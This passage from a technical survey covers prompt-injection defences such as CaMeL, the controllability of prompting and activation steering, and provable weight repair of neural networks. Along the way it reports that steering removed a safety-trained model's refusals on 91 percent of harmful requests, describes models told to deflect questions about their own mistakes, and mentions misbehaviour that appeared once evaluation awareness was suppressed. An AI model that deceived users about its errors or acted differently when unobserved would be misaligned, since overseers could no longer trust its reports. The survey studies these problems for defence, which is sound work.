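*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger loss in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) and Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that delegate work to one another, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

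| Test | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all four areas (*SecureClaw*) | As adapted from the released version | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 completed |
| AgentDojo, banking (Garby and colleagues) | On | None in the completed runs | 18 of 48 completed, about half as many as with the checks off |
| Professional tasks for several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Off | Not measured on these tasks | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed, on average |
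| Computer use (Foerster and colleagues) | Off | Stops injected instructions, but not false data | At most 57 percent of frontier models' usual performance |

Some of the loss follows directly from the guarantee. The privileged model has to plan for everything it might need to do before it sees any data, and it can't change the plan when the data turn out differently. This is especially hard on a computer screen, where the average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. Policies also help less there, because the same kind of click might open a menu or delete a file.

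More capable models plan better, so the performance loss seems to be shrinking. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average, compared with 21.6 across all five. Defended agents also need more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the defended agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

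Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically extend to several agents that give one another tasks. They propose an extended version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and untrusted data apart in messages between agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the extended version. The extension lowered the completion rate for professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

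Checks at each tool call also can't make an agent finish what it started. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and tests rules such as "every opened ticket must later be closed" along every possible path. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. Because the software treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, it can reject safe plans.

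Someone still has to write these policies and keep them up to date. When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the system can ask a person, but Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything.

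## Can prompts or steering produce the wanted behaviour from every starting point?

A payment cap stops the shop's assistant from overpaying, but it can't make the assistant write a good reply. Suppose the shop wants formal replies to business customers. Without changing the model's weights, it could ask for formality in the instructions, send drafts back with corrections, or steer the model's activations. Before relying on one of these methods, the shop would want to know whether the method can produce a formal reply at all, and whether it can do so in every conversation.

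### What control inputs can achieve

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, these are separate questions. Cheng and colleagues apply its terms to conversations with a model. A conversation begins with a prompt. At each turn, the operator supplies a control input, such as another message, and the model replies. A program then measures a property of the reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1.

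An output is reachable from a starting prompt if some sequence of control inputs leads to it. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting prompt after the same number of turns.

Controllability fails if there is a single exception, so Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which contains the outputs reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting prompts. In their example, a conversation can open in four ways (with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey"), and the operator asks for a sentence of a certain length. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, they form the α-controllable set for α = 0.25. The three openings can differ between lengths, so there may be no opening from which all four lengths are reachable.

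Two simplifications make these sets possible to estimate. First, a reply counts as reaching a target score if its own score is within a chosen margin of the target, since a model that writes text can't hit every number between 0 and 1 exactly. Second, the estimate only has to include outputs that occur with probability at least p when the operator picks control inputs at random from a chosen distribution.

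### How many starting prompts to sample

Cheng and colleagues test which outputs are reachable from one starting prompt by running m conversations with random control inputs and recording the outputs. If there are N possible outputs, or bands of scores, the chance of missing one or more that each have a probability of at least p is at most N × (1 − p)^m. With ten bands of formality and p = 0.05, 104 conversations bring this chance below 5 percent. When they checked the bound on one model, about 40 conversations were enough.

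They repeat this for k randomly chosen starting prompts and keep only the outputs that occur for all of them. If an output is reachable from less than a share 1 − α of starting prompts, it survives this process with a probability below (1 − α)^k. The number of starting prompts needed is

k ≥ log(ε × δ) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error from outputs wrongly included in the estimated set, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, so the operator needs 57 starting prompts.

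The operator needs 597 samples to cover 99 percent of starting prompts instead of 90, and 5,989 to cover 99.9 percent. As α approaches 0, log(1 − α) also approaches 0, and k grows without limit. Sampling therefore can't certify that an output is reachable from every starting prompt, just as a test with no failures can't prove that the failure rate is zero.

The formula also assumes that none of the k reachable sets has missed anything. If each is complete with probability 1 − δ_R, the overall confidence is

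(1 − δ) × (1 − δ_R)^k

With δ_R = 0.05 and 57 starting prompts, this is only about 5 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, the operator could set δ to 0.025, which requires 64 starting prompts, and δ_R to 0.0004, which requires 198 conversations per reachable set instead of 104. The whole estimate then takes about 12,700 conversations.

### Tests on the formality of text

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three small language models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B). They asked each model for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality, and a separate network scored the reply. If the score missed the requested level, they gave the model its score in the next message and told it whether the text was too formal or too informal. They allowed up to five turns per conversation and set α to 0.1.

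Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. The researchers then added five sample texts, labelled with their formality levels, to the first request. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were controllable over the full range by the fifth turn, at 95 percent confidence, but SmolLM3-3B was not. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with the examples helped more than five turns of feedback without them, while for SmolLM3-3B the five turns of feedback helped more.

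Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were controllable over more of the formality range. But results on one task were a poor predictor of results on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B was controllable on 61 percent of the range and Qwen3-4B on only 7 percent.

### Reachable outputs can still be unreliable

An output can be reachable even if asking for it hardly makes it more likely. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. Two of them, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. To get a particular saturation, an operator would have to keep generating images until one happened to have it.

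Corrections don't always help either. In one conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a text that was 96.31 percent formal. The model received feedback four times that its text was too formal, but it kept returning versions of one sentence, which began "Kindly proceed to the designated location", and the formality scores stayed above 99.6 percent.

A model can also be accurate on average without being controllable, so measuring only average accuracy can miss the problem. When asked for an even or odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind, but it failed the controllability test on this task because its results depended on how the conversation had begun.

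Cheng and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only for one distribution of starting prompts, one distribution of control inputs and one measuring program. Their starting prompts were conversation openings unrelated to formality. They point out that models may need longer conversations when the earlier text conflicts with the request, as Wolf and colleagues found. The shop would need a new estimate if its business customers began writing in slang or if it reworded its corrections.

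The method is also better at showing that a wanted reply is reachable than that an unwanted one isn't. It can miss outputs that are rare under random control inputs, but a dishonest customer doesn't choose messages at random. A smaller p would catch rarer outputs within the chosen distribution, at a price. With eight bands, 95 percent confidence and p = 0.001, the formula requires 5,073 conversations for a single starting prompt. (Cheng and colleagues print 2,204 for this example, apparently because they mixed base-10 and natural logarithms.)

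### How steering works

The experiments used prompts, but the definitions allow any control input, including steering. To steer a model, software adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations h at some layer:

h′ = h + λv

Researchers usually compute the vector v by running the model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtracting the average activations for the second group from those for the first. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on formal texts and (1, 2) on casual ones. Then v would be (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, the activations (1, 1) would become (2, 0.5), and the later layers would compute the reply from the new values.

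More strength doesn't always produce more of the behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified language model. In their model, steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by e^(λM) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. M is high for tokens that are much more common after texts with the wanted behaviour than after the others. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

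| Next token | M | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% | 1% |
| "sorry" | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| "kindly" | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% | 97% |

As the steering strength λ increases, the probability of "sorry" rises to a peak and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern. At λ = 3, the model would write "kindly" nearly every time, whatever the customer had asked. The peak also shifts with the context, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another.

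The proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Neither is true of a real language model, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that experiments on eleven models support their predictions.

### How often steering succeeds

Some behaviours respond to steering much better than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with telling the model how to behave. A second language model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

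| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak found that steering changed general tendencies about as well as prompting did. It did much worse when the behaviour required particular knowledge, which a single vector probably can't supply. Steering also made responses much less relevant and coherent. Across all trials, the judge's average score for relevance was 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. The gap between the positive and negative examples didn't predict success, so an operator has to test a vector to find out whether it works. They steered only one model, at one layer.

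Whether steering works also depends on the prompt and the steering strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts and collected 1.4 million answers. Depending on the model and the type of vector, between 11 and 23 percent of answers both showed the concept and responded coherently to the prompt. These rates include many strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so an operator who chose the strength well would do better. But the range of strengths that worked varied a great deal between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. Surface features such as emojis were harder to produce than a tone or a persona.

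Since no single strength suits every prompt, Fan and colleagues also searched for one for each prompt. They trained a classifier to predict from the activations at the first few tokens whether an answer would succeed, and tried the most promising strengths first. With up to 20 tries per prompt, this found about 98 percent of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating about 11 percent as much text. This shows only that many prompts each have some strength that works, which is a weaker result than one strength working for all of them. To use the method in its chatbot, the shop would also need a judge to check each finished answer, and any guarantee would depend on that judge.

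Steering can also damage abilities it was not meant to affect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering seven behaviours up and down in each, which gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested that strength on new data. It passed if the effect remained and the losses stayed within the limit, allowing for sampling error.

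| Allowed loss in accuracy | Cases where any steering fitted the budget | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The effects carried over well to new data, where they changed the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 points on the data Raj used to choose the settings. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, but most failed because they lost accuracy. Raj cautions that part of this may be due to the wide error margins rather than real damage.

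A budget protects only the abilities it measures. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on a set of maths problems that Raj hadn't used for selection fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

### Steering outside its training distribution

The most encouraging results concern honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. One system prompt tells the model to report truthfully, and another tells it to deflect. They obtained an honesty direction from the difference between the model's activations under the two prompts.

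Two of their methods steer only when necessary. Software measures how far a token's activations lie along the honesty direction and compares this number, ρ, with a threshold m. If ρ is below m, one method replaces it with its mirror image, 2m − ρ. With m = 5, a value of 2 becomes 8, while a value of 6 stays the same. This preserved the models' general abilities better than adding the same vector everywhere, and caused much less repetition in long conversations.

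When a malicious system prompt told the Llama model to deflect, steering brought its honesty score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with little loss of coherence. The same direction also helped in situations unlike the 50 scenarios. It raised scores on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, reduced deception in the game Among Us, and doubled the rate at which an audit uncovered behaviours that researchers had trained models to hide. It also restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. That model's dishonesty came from its weights, so no change to the system prompt would have removed the source.

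Raj's results outside the original data are more mixed. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from examples in one subject area and tested them in another. The vectors shifted sycophancy in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear effect in the original area, the median case kept 46.5 percent of that effect in the new area. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers, steering for and against sycophancy still worked as intended. But steering against hallucination raised the average hallucination score as much as steering for it did, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0-to-4 scale.

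Differences in set-up may explain some of this disagreement. Herbster and colleagues used models several times larger than Raj's, focused on one well-separated trait, and chose their settings on free-form answers, whereas Raj used two-way choices. Together the results suggest that steering can carry over to new situations, but that an operator has to check this for each behaviour. They don't set an upper limit on failures. The mirror formula fixes exactly where an activation ends up along the honesty direction, but only tests can show whether the resulting answer is honest.

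### Internal states that no prompt produces

Steering acts inside the network, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that it almost always puts the model into states that no prompt could produce. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to activations does not reach every point in the activation space.

The intuition comes from counting. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one set of activations at a given layer and token position. In exact arithmetic these are isolated points in a continuous space. For some prompt to reproduce a steered state, the steering vector would have to lead from one of these points exactly to another. The proof goes roughly as follows:

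1. Take a steered prompt and any unsteered one, and let g be the squared distance between their activations. The value of g depends on the network's weights, and it is zero only if the activations match.
2. If the network is built from smooth functions, g is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero so rarely that random weights hit a zero with probability 0. For example, a polynomial such as x² − 4 has only two zeros, and a random real number will almost surely be neither.
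3. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. For this pair of prompts, random weights therefore give a match with probability 0.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also 0.
5. Real models start from random weights, and earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that a finite number of training steps doesn't undo this kind of result.

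The theorem covers steering vectors that are random or computed in the usual way, as a difference of averages. Someone could design a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ again at the next.

The argument is weaker on real computers because they round numbers. A layer with 2,048 activations of 16 bits each has at most 2^32,768 possible states, or about 10^9,864, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^10,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens. Some of those prompts must therefore share a state at their last token, which would almost surely never happen in exact arithmetic. So the theorem can't rule out that a prompt matches a steered state, though this doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover rounding numbers to fewer bits, but they found no match in a model stored in a 4-bit format.

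They also searched three models with about a billion parameters or fewer for prompts whose activations match the steered ones. Their search program tries every token at each position until the activations match. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but it failed at the first token of every prompt when the activations were steered. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which led to the unsteered answer. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original.

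### What tests with prompts leave out

The theorem is about internal states, and different states can lead to the same answer. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues steered a model so that it stopped refusing harmful requests, then tried to get the same effect by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. So the theorem doesn't rule out getting the same behaviour from a prompt as from steering. A prompt might also produce activations so close to the steered ones that the answer is the same, but Mishra and colleagues leave that possibility for later work.

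Testing an unsteered model with prompts provides no evidence about how a steered one behaves, and neither does a proof about the unsteered model. If the shop wants to use steering in its assistant, it has to test the assistant with steering on, and test it again whenever it changes the steering vector or strength.

If outsiders can download the weights, the developer also has to consider what they could do by steering. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to test a Llama model that had been given extra safety training. A simple attack that didn't change the activations never succeeded, while steering succeeded on 91 percent of the requests. Someone who can only send text to a model can't steer it, so Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of weakness separately.

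When developers steer a model to learn about its ordinary behaviour, the results are harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers steered a model to suppress its awareness that it was being evaluated. Unsafe behaviour increased, and in one trial the model was misaligned 8 percent of the time. The steered model may have behaved as it would if it believed the situation was real, or it may have misbehaved because its activations were unlike any that a real conversation produces. Angell and colleagues' method for estimating the probability of rare harmful answers avoids this ambiguity because it reweights the steered model's answers by the unsteered model's probabilities.

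## Can a fault be repaired by a small change to the weights, with proof?

Steering must run with every reply, and it shifts a model's behaviour in general. An operator who knows exactly which inputs the model gets wrong may prefer to change a few weights once, to correct the model's responses to those inputs without changing its other behaviour. Provable repair methods compute such a change and prove that it corrects the listed faults.

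### Repair as constrained optimisation

A repair method looks for the smallest change to the weights that corrects the output on every listed fault and preserves the output on every input in a second list.

Take a layer with two weights, (0.2, 0.1), which multiplies two features by these weights and adds the results. For an input with features (1, 2), the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Suppose it should be 1. A change (a, b) to the weights has to satisfy

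a + 2b = 0.6

Many changes to the weights repair the fault, and the one with the smallest sum of squares is (0.12, 0.24). It also leaves the output unchanged for an input with features (2, −1), because 2 × 0.12 − 0.24 = 0.

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size. If we measure it by the sum of the absolute changes to the weights, the smallest change is (0, 0.3), which lowers the output at (2, −1) from 0.3 to 0. An operator who cares about that output should therefore list it as a condition.

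Sometimes no change to this layer can fix the faulty output and preserve the other. If the input to preserve has features (2, 4), its output is twice the output for (1, 2) whatever the weights are, so raising the faulty output from 0.4 to 1 also raises the other from 0.8 to 2. The repair would have to change an earlier layer so that the two inputs' features are no longer proportional. Alternatively, the operator could relax the condition. If the second output only has to stay above 0.5, a value of 2 is acceptable.

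### Separating activations from values

Deeper networks are harder to repair because changing a weight that feeds a ReLU unit can change both the unit's slope and the point where it switches on. For example, if we change the second term of the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) to ReLU(2x − 0.5), the term becomes steeper and switches on at x = 0.25 instead of 0.5. The output for a fixed input therefore doesn't change in proportion to the weight, and finding the best change is NP-hard.

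Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, make two copies of the network. One, the activation channel, only determines which units are on. The other, the value channel, uses that on-off pattern to compute the output. If the repair changes only one layer of the value channel, the pattern for each input stays fixed and the output depends linearly on the change. The conditions the repair must meet then form a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The software returns the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the conditions, or a proof that none does.

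The same separation lets a repair cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output of the small network must not exceed 0.4 for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair may change only the weight on x in the first term, from 1 to 1 + a:

1. The pattern of active units changes only at x = 0.5, so the range splits into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1].
2. On each piece the output is a straight line, before and after the repair. A straight line stays below 0.4 if both its ends do.
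3. The ends have the outputs 0 and 0.5 + 0.5a on the left piece, and 0.5 + 0.5a and 0.5 + a on the right.
4. All of these are at most 0.4 if a is −0.2 or lower, so the smallest repair lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8.

With more input variables, the pieces become polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and the method checks their corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this polytope repair, and they call the version for individual inputs point repair.

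One repair program was tested on an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters that classified only 18.6 percent of 752 unusual photographs correctly. For seven of the ten layers it tried, the program found a change to that layer's weights that corrected the classifier on all 752. It proved that no such change existed for two other layers and ran out of time on the last. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning on the same photographs.

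For handwritten digits, they repaired every point on 100 lines, each leading from a clear image to a foggy version of it. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5 to as much as 65.5 percent. Fine-tuning raised it to 79.5 percent with one learning rate and 57.2 percent with another, and the worse setting lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points. Fine-tuning with the better learning rate therefore generalised better than the repair here, but it gave no proof about the points between its samples.

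The third test used one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which violated a safety property. The repair took 21 seconds and corrected the network on ten flat slices through the input space. It introduced no errors in 5,466 situations that the network had handled correctly, whereas fine-tuning introduced 650. In measurements outside the slices, the repair also corrected 94.7 percent of the violations, but the proof does not cover those. The proof could not cover the whole property, which concerns a five-dimensional region, because the method for finding the pieces worked only in one or two dimensions for networks of this size.

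### Patches that leave distant inputs alone

A small change to the weights can still have a large effect on the outputs. Separating the channels can even make the output jump. If the weight in the second term of the small network rises from 1 to 2 in the value channel alone, the term still switches on at x = 0.5, but its value there is now 0.5 instead of 0, so the output drops suddenly from 0.5 to 0.

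Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, therefore measure a repair by how much it changes the outputs. Their method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network. In their example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output more than 2, but it outputs 3 at the corner (1, 1). All the violations lie in one linear region, a set of inputs with the same pattern of active units, where the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The patch has two parts:

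- A correction of −½x₁ − ½x₂, which a linear program finds. It brings the corner down from 3 to exactly 2.
- A support network that equals 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, so that the correction acts almost only where the fault is.

Fu and Li prove that this kind of repair always exists for a ReLU network and that it corrects the whole region. If the support network falls off steeply enough, the repair is also local and minimal. Local means that outputs stay exactly the same in every linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one, and that correct neighbouring regions remain correct, so a later patch can't undo an earlier one. Minimal means that the largest change in output is as small as possible among repaired networks that are linear on the repaired region.

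A patch could even handle the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the one-layer example, if they lie in linear regions that don't touch.

Fu and Li's experiments show the drawbacks of local repair. They repaired up to 100 misread digits from a test set on which the network was 98.0 percent accurate. Accuracy on that set rose to 98.1 percent after 10 repairs, 98.5 percent after 50 and 99.0 percent after 100. If the set has the usual 10,000 digits, the repaired digits alone account for those gains, which suggests that the patches corrected hardly any others. Patches also make the network larger. A simplified collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters needed about 66 more for each of 87 faulty regions, or some 5,700 in total.

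For large image classifiers, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer, which keeps the computation manageable. The guarantee of locality then applies to that layer's features rather than to the images themselves, and two very different images can have similar features.

Other methods repair a neighbourhood around each fault without checking its corners, because a box in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in a small image of a digit, has about 10^236 of them. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) train a patch for each neighbourhood to reduce a verifier's bound on the violation, in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. When the bound reaches zero, the verifier has proved the property for the whole neighbourhood. If it never does, the method returns a network without a guarantee.

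*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to classifiers that treat people differently because of attributes such as gender or age. The method combines some gradient training with an exact solver for the last layer. The repaired classifier provably gives the same decision to everyone in a set of similar people around each listed case. Unfairness across the entire input space fell by 93 percent on average, but this figure is again measured rather than proven.

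### WARP: repairing a language classifier

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend repair to transformers that classify text. They used BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on two tasks with two possible answers each. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. The faults were 47 to 108 examples altered to mislead classifiers, for instance by swapping or misspelling words.

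Earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the last layer, which here has 2 × 768 weights. WARP changes the layer before it, which has 768 × 768. For each input, the gap is the score of the wanted answer minus the highest score of any other, so a positive gap means a correct answer. The method solves a quadratic program:

minimise (ρ/2) × |β|² + λ × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to

- gapᵢ + aᵢ · β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for every listed fault i
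- gapⱼ + bⱼ · β ≥ 0.3 for every input j to preserve

Here β contains the numbers that describe the weight change, and the vectors aᵢ and bⱼ give the predicted effect of that change on each gap. The slack ξᵢ, which can't be negative, lets a fault fall short of its target with a penalty set by λ, and ρ sets the penalty for a large change.

The predictions are first-order approximations, which treat each curve as a straight line. BERT's repaired layer uses the function tanh, which has slope 1 at zero. If a unit's input rises from 0 to 0.5, the predicted output is 0.5, but the true output is 0.46. WARP therefore solves the program, updates the weights, recomputes the predictions and repeats until every listed fault has a true gap of at least 1. This took four to six rounds and at most 77 seconds.

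Hsu and colleagues give three guarantees for individual inputs:

- If the procedure finishes, every listed fault has a gap of at least 1. This holds exactly, because the procedure checks the actual network before it stops.
- Every preserved input keeps a gap of at least 0.3, as far as the approximation is accurate. On SST-2, 2 of 800 preserved inputs fell slightly short for DistilBERT and 14 of 800 for BERT, though the models still classified all of them correctly.
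- Each repaired input has a radius, computed from its gap and a Lipschitz constant, within which the answer can't change.

The certified radius applies to the numbers that enter the repaired layer, not to the wording of the text. In random tests, the answer typically first changed at 25 to 400 times this radius, so the certificate is very conservative. Of 1,207 new attack sentences for DistilBERT on SST-2, only 5 came within 20 radii of a repaired one, so the certificates give almost no information about new attacks.

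The procedure also needs a layer whose weights have enough influence on the answer. If they have too little, Hsu and colleagues first fine-tune that layer and the last one on eight separate examples. In all four combinations of model and task, the version they chose to repair had gone through 4 to 27 steps of this training, so all the reported repairs involved a very small amount of retraining.

They compared the repair with fine-tuning all layers and with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, which they applied only to the repaired layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

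| Task and model | Method | Listed faults | Other ordinary inputs | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | LoRA | 75.9 | 97.5 | 56.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100 | 93.6 | 50.2 |
| | WARP | 100 | 91.4 | 69.0 |
| SST-2, BERT | LoRA | 91.9 | 98.0 | 60.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100 | 93.8 | 56.7 |
| | WARP | 100 | 92.7 | 64.7 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | LoRA | 62.7 | 97.0 | 32.3 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100 | 80.8 | 36.3 |
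| | WARP | 100 | 83.8 | 44.1 |
| RTE, BERT | LoRA | 45.5 | 99.0 | 40.6 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100 | 87.4 | 40.1 |
| | WARP | 100 | 86.2 | 47.9 |

WARP did best on new attacks every time, but on RTE it still scored below the 50 percent expected from chance. Full fine-tuning also corrected every listed fault, which anyone can confirm by running the fine-tuned network on the list. For a finite list, therefore, the proof that the faults are gone adds little to this check. The quadratic program's advantage is that it makes preservation an explicit condition.

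That condition protects only the inputs on the list. The "other ordinary inputs" are ones the model classified correctly just before the repair, so DistilBERT lost 172 of 2,000 correct answers on SST-2 (8.6 percent) while keeping all 800 on the preservation list. When Hsu and colleagues left that list empty, accuracy on other inputs fell to 0.8 percent. With 2,400 preserved inputs, accuracy on other inputs rose to 95.8 percent, but accuracy on new attacks fell from 69.0 to 64.3 percent.

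### Editing large language models without proof

For large language models, researchers mostly use heuristic editing methods, which come without guarantees. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, locate weights that seem to store a fact and change them so that the model gives a new answer. The shop could use them to change the return period its assistant gives from 30 days to 14. It would then have to test whether the assistant gives the new answer however the question is worded, whether it draws the right conclusions (a parcel that arrived 20 days ago can't be returned), and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

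Unrelated answers often change. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that methods which edit weights consistently damaged core abilities, and that simply retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt worked better in every condition they tested. They offer a geometric explanation. A layer's activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so they measure the effect of an edit in each direction as

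relative change = shift caused by the edit / usual variation in that direction

In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variation in the widest direction was about 128 million times that in the narrowest. A shift that would be negligible in a wide direction can therefore overwhelm the normal signal in a narrow one, and further edits can add to the distortion. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the narrow directions carry anything important, so the evidence linking this distortion to lost abilities comes from their experiments, not from the geometry.

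Newer methods may do better. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two rival methods fell to almost zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits and a third did by 500, while the paper's own method stayed close to the original model. Both papers tested methods they proposed, so their results call for some caution. *MedKIT* (2026), an evaluation using medical knowledge, found that MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit changed answers to related questions and weakened general abilities, while methods that left the weights alone did negligible harm.

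Fine-tuning can also undo edits. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to a Llama 2 model fell from 93 to 50 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA.

Some recent work has language models design the repair. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model repaired a damaged copy of itself and raised the copy's accuracy from 7.3 to 70.2 percent across six benchmarks, although it had tested the repair only on maths problems in text. Benchmark scores can't establish that nothing else changed, and *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) warns that a repair which restores a model's completions may still alter unrelated outputs.

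### From classifiers to frontier models

A classifier gives its answer in one forward pass, so a repair can correct it by changing the gap between two scores. A language model needs a forward pass for every token of its reply. Suppose the shop finds a message that makes its assistant pay out 5,000 dollars. A repair might ensure that, right after this message, the first word of a refusal scores higher than the start of a payment call. But the assistant could still begin with "Certainly", write two more sentences and then make the payment, at a point the repair didn't cover.

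Scoring the right token highest also isn't enough if the software samples. With only two candidate tokens and a gap of 1 between their scores, the wrong one still has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. Reducing this to one in a billion would take a gap of about 21. Hsu and colleagues say that many generative models contain the kind of layers their method needs, but they leave adapting it to these models for future work and note that this may require a new definition of the gap.

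The other difficulty is that developers of frontier models want to remove whole classes of faults, such as overpaying in response to any persuasive message. After DistilBERT was repaired on 108 misleading sentences, it was still wrong on 31 percent of new ones made with the same six techniques. Polytope repair can cover infinitely many inputs if someone can describe them as a numerical region, such as the line from a clear image of a digit to a foggy one, but nobody has such a description for persuasive messages.

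A repair can also invalidate evidence collected before it. For a REASSURE patch applied at the input, the locality theorem guarantees that earlier proofs still hold in every region that the repaired one doesn't touch. Editing a shared layer of a large language model leaves no such region, so the shop would have to test its assistant again after teaching it the new return period.

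## When must a model be retrained?

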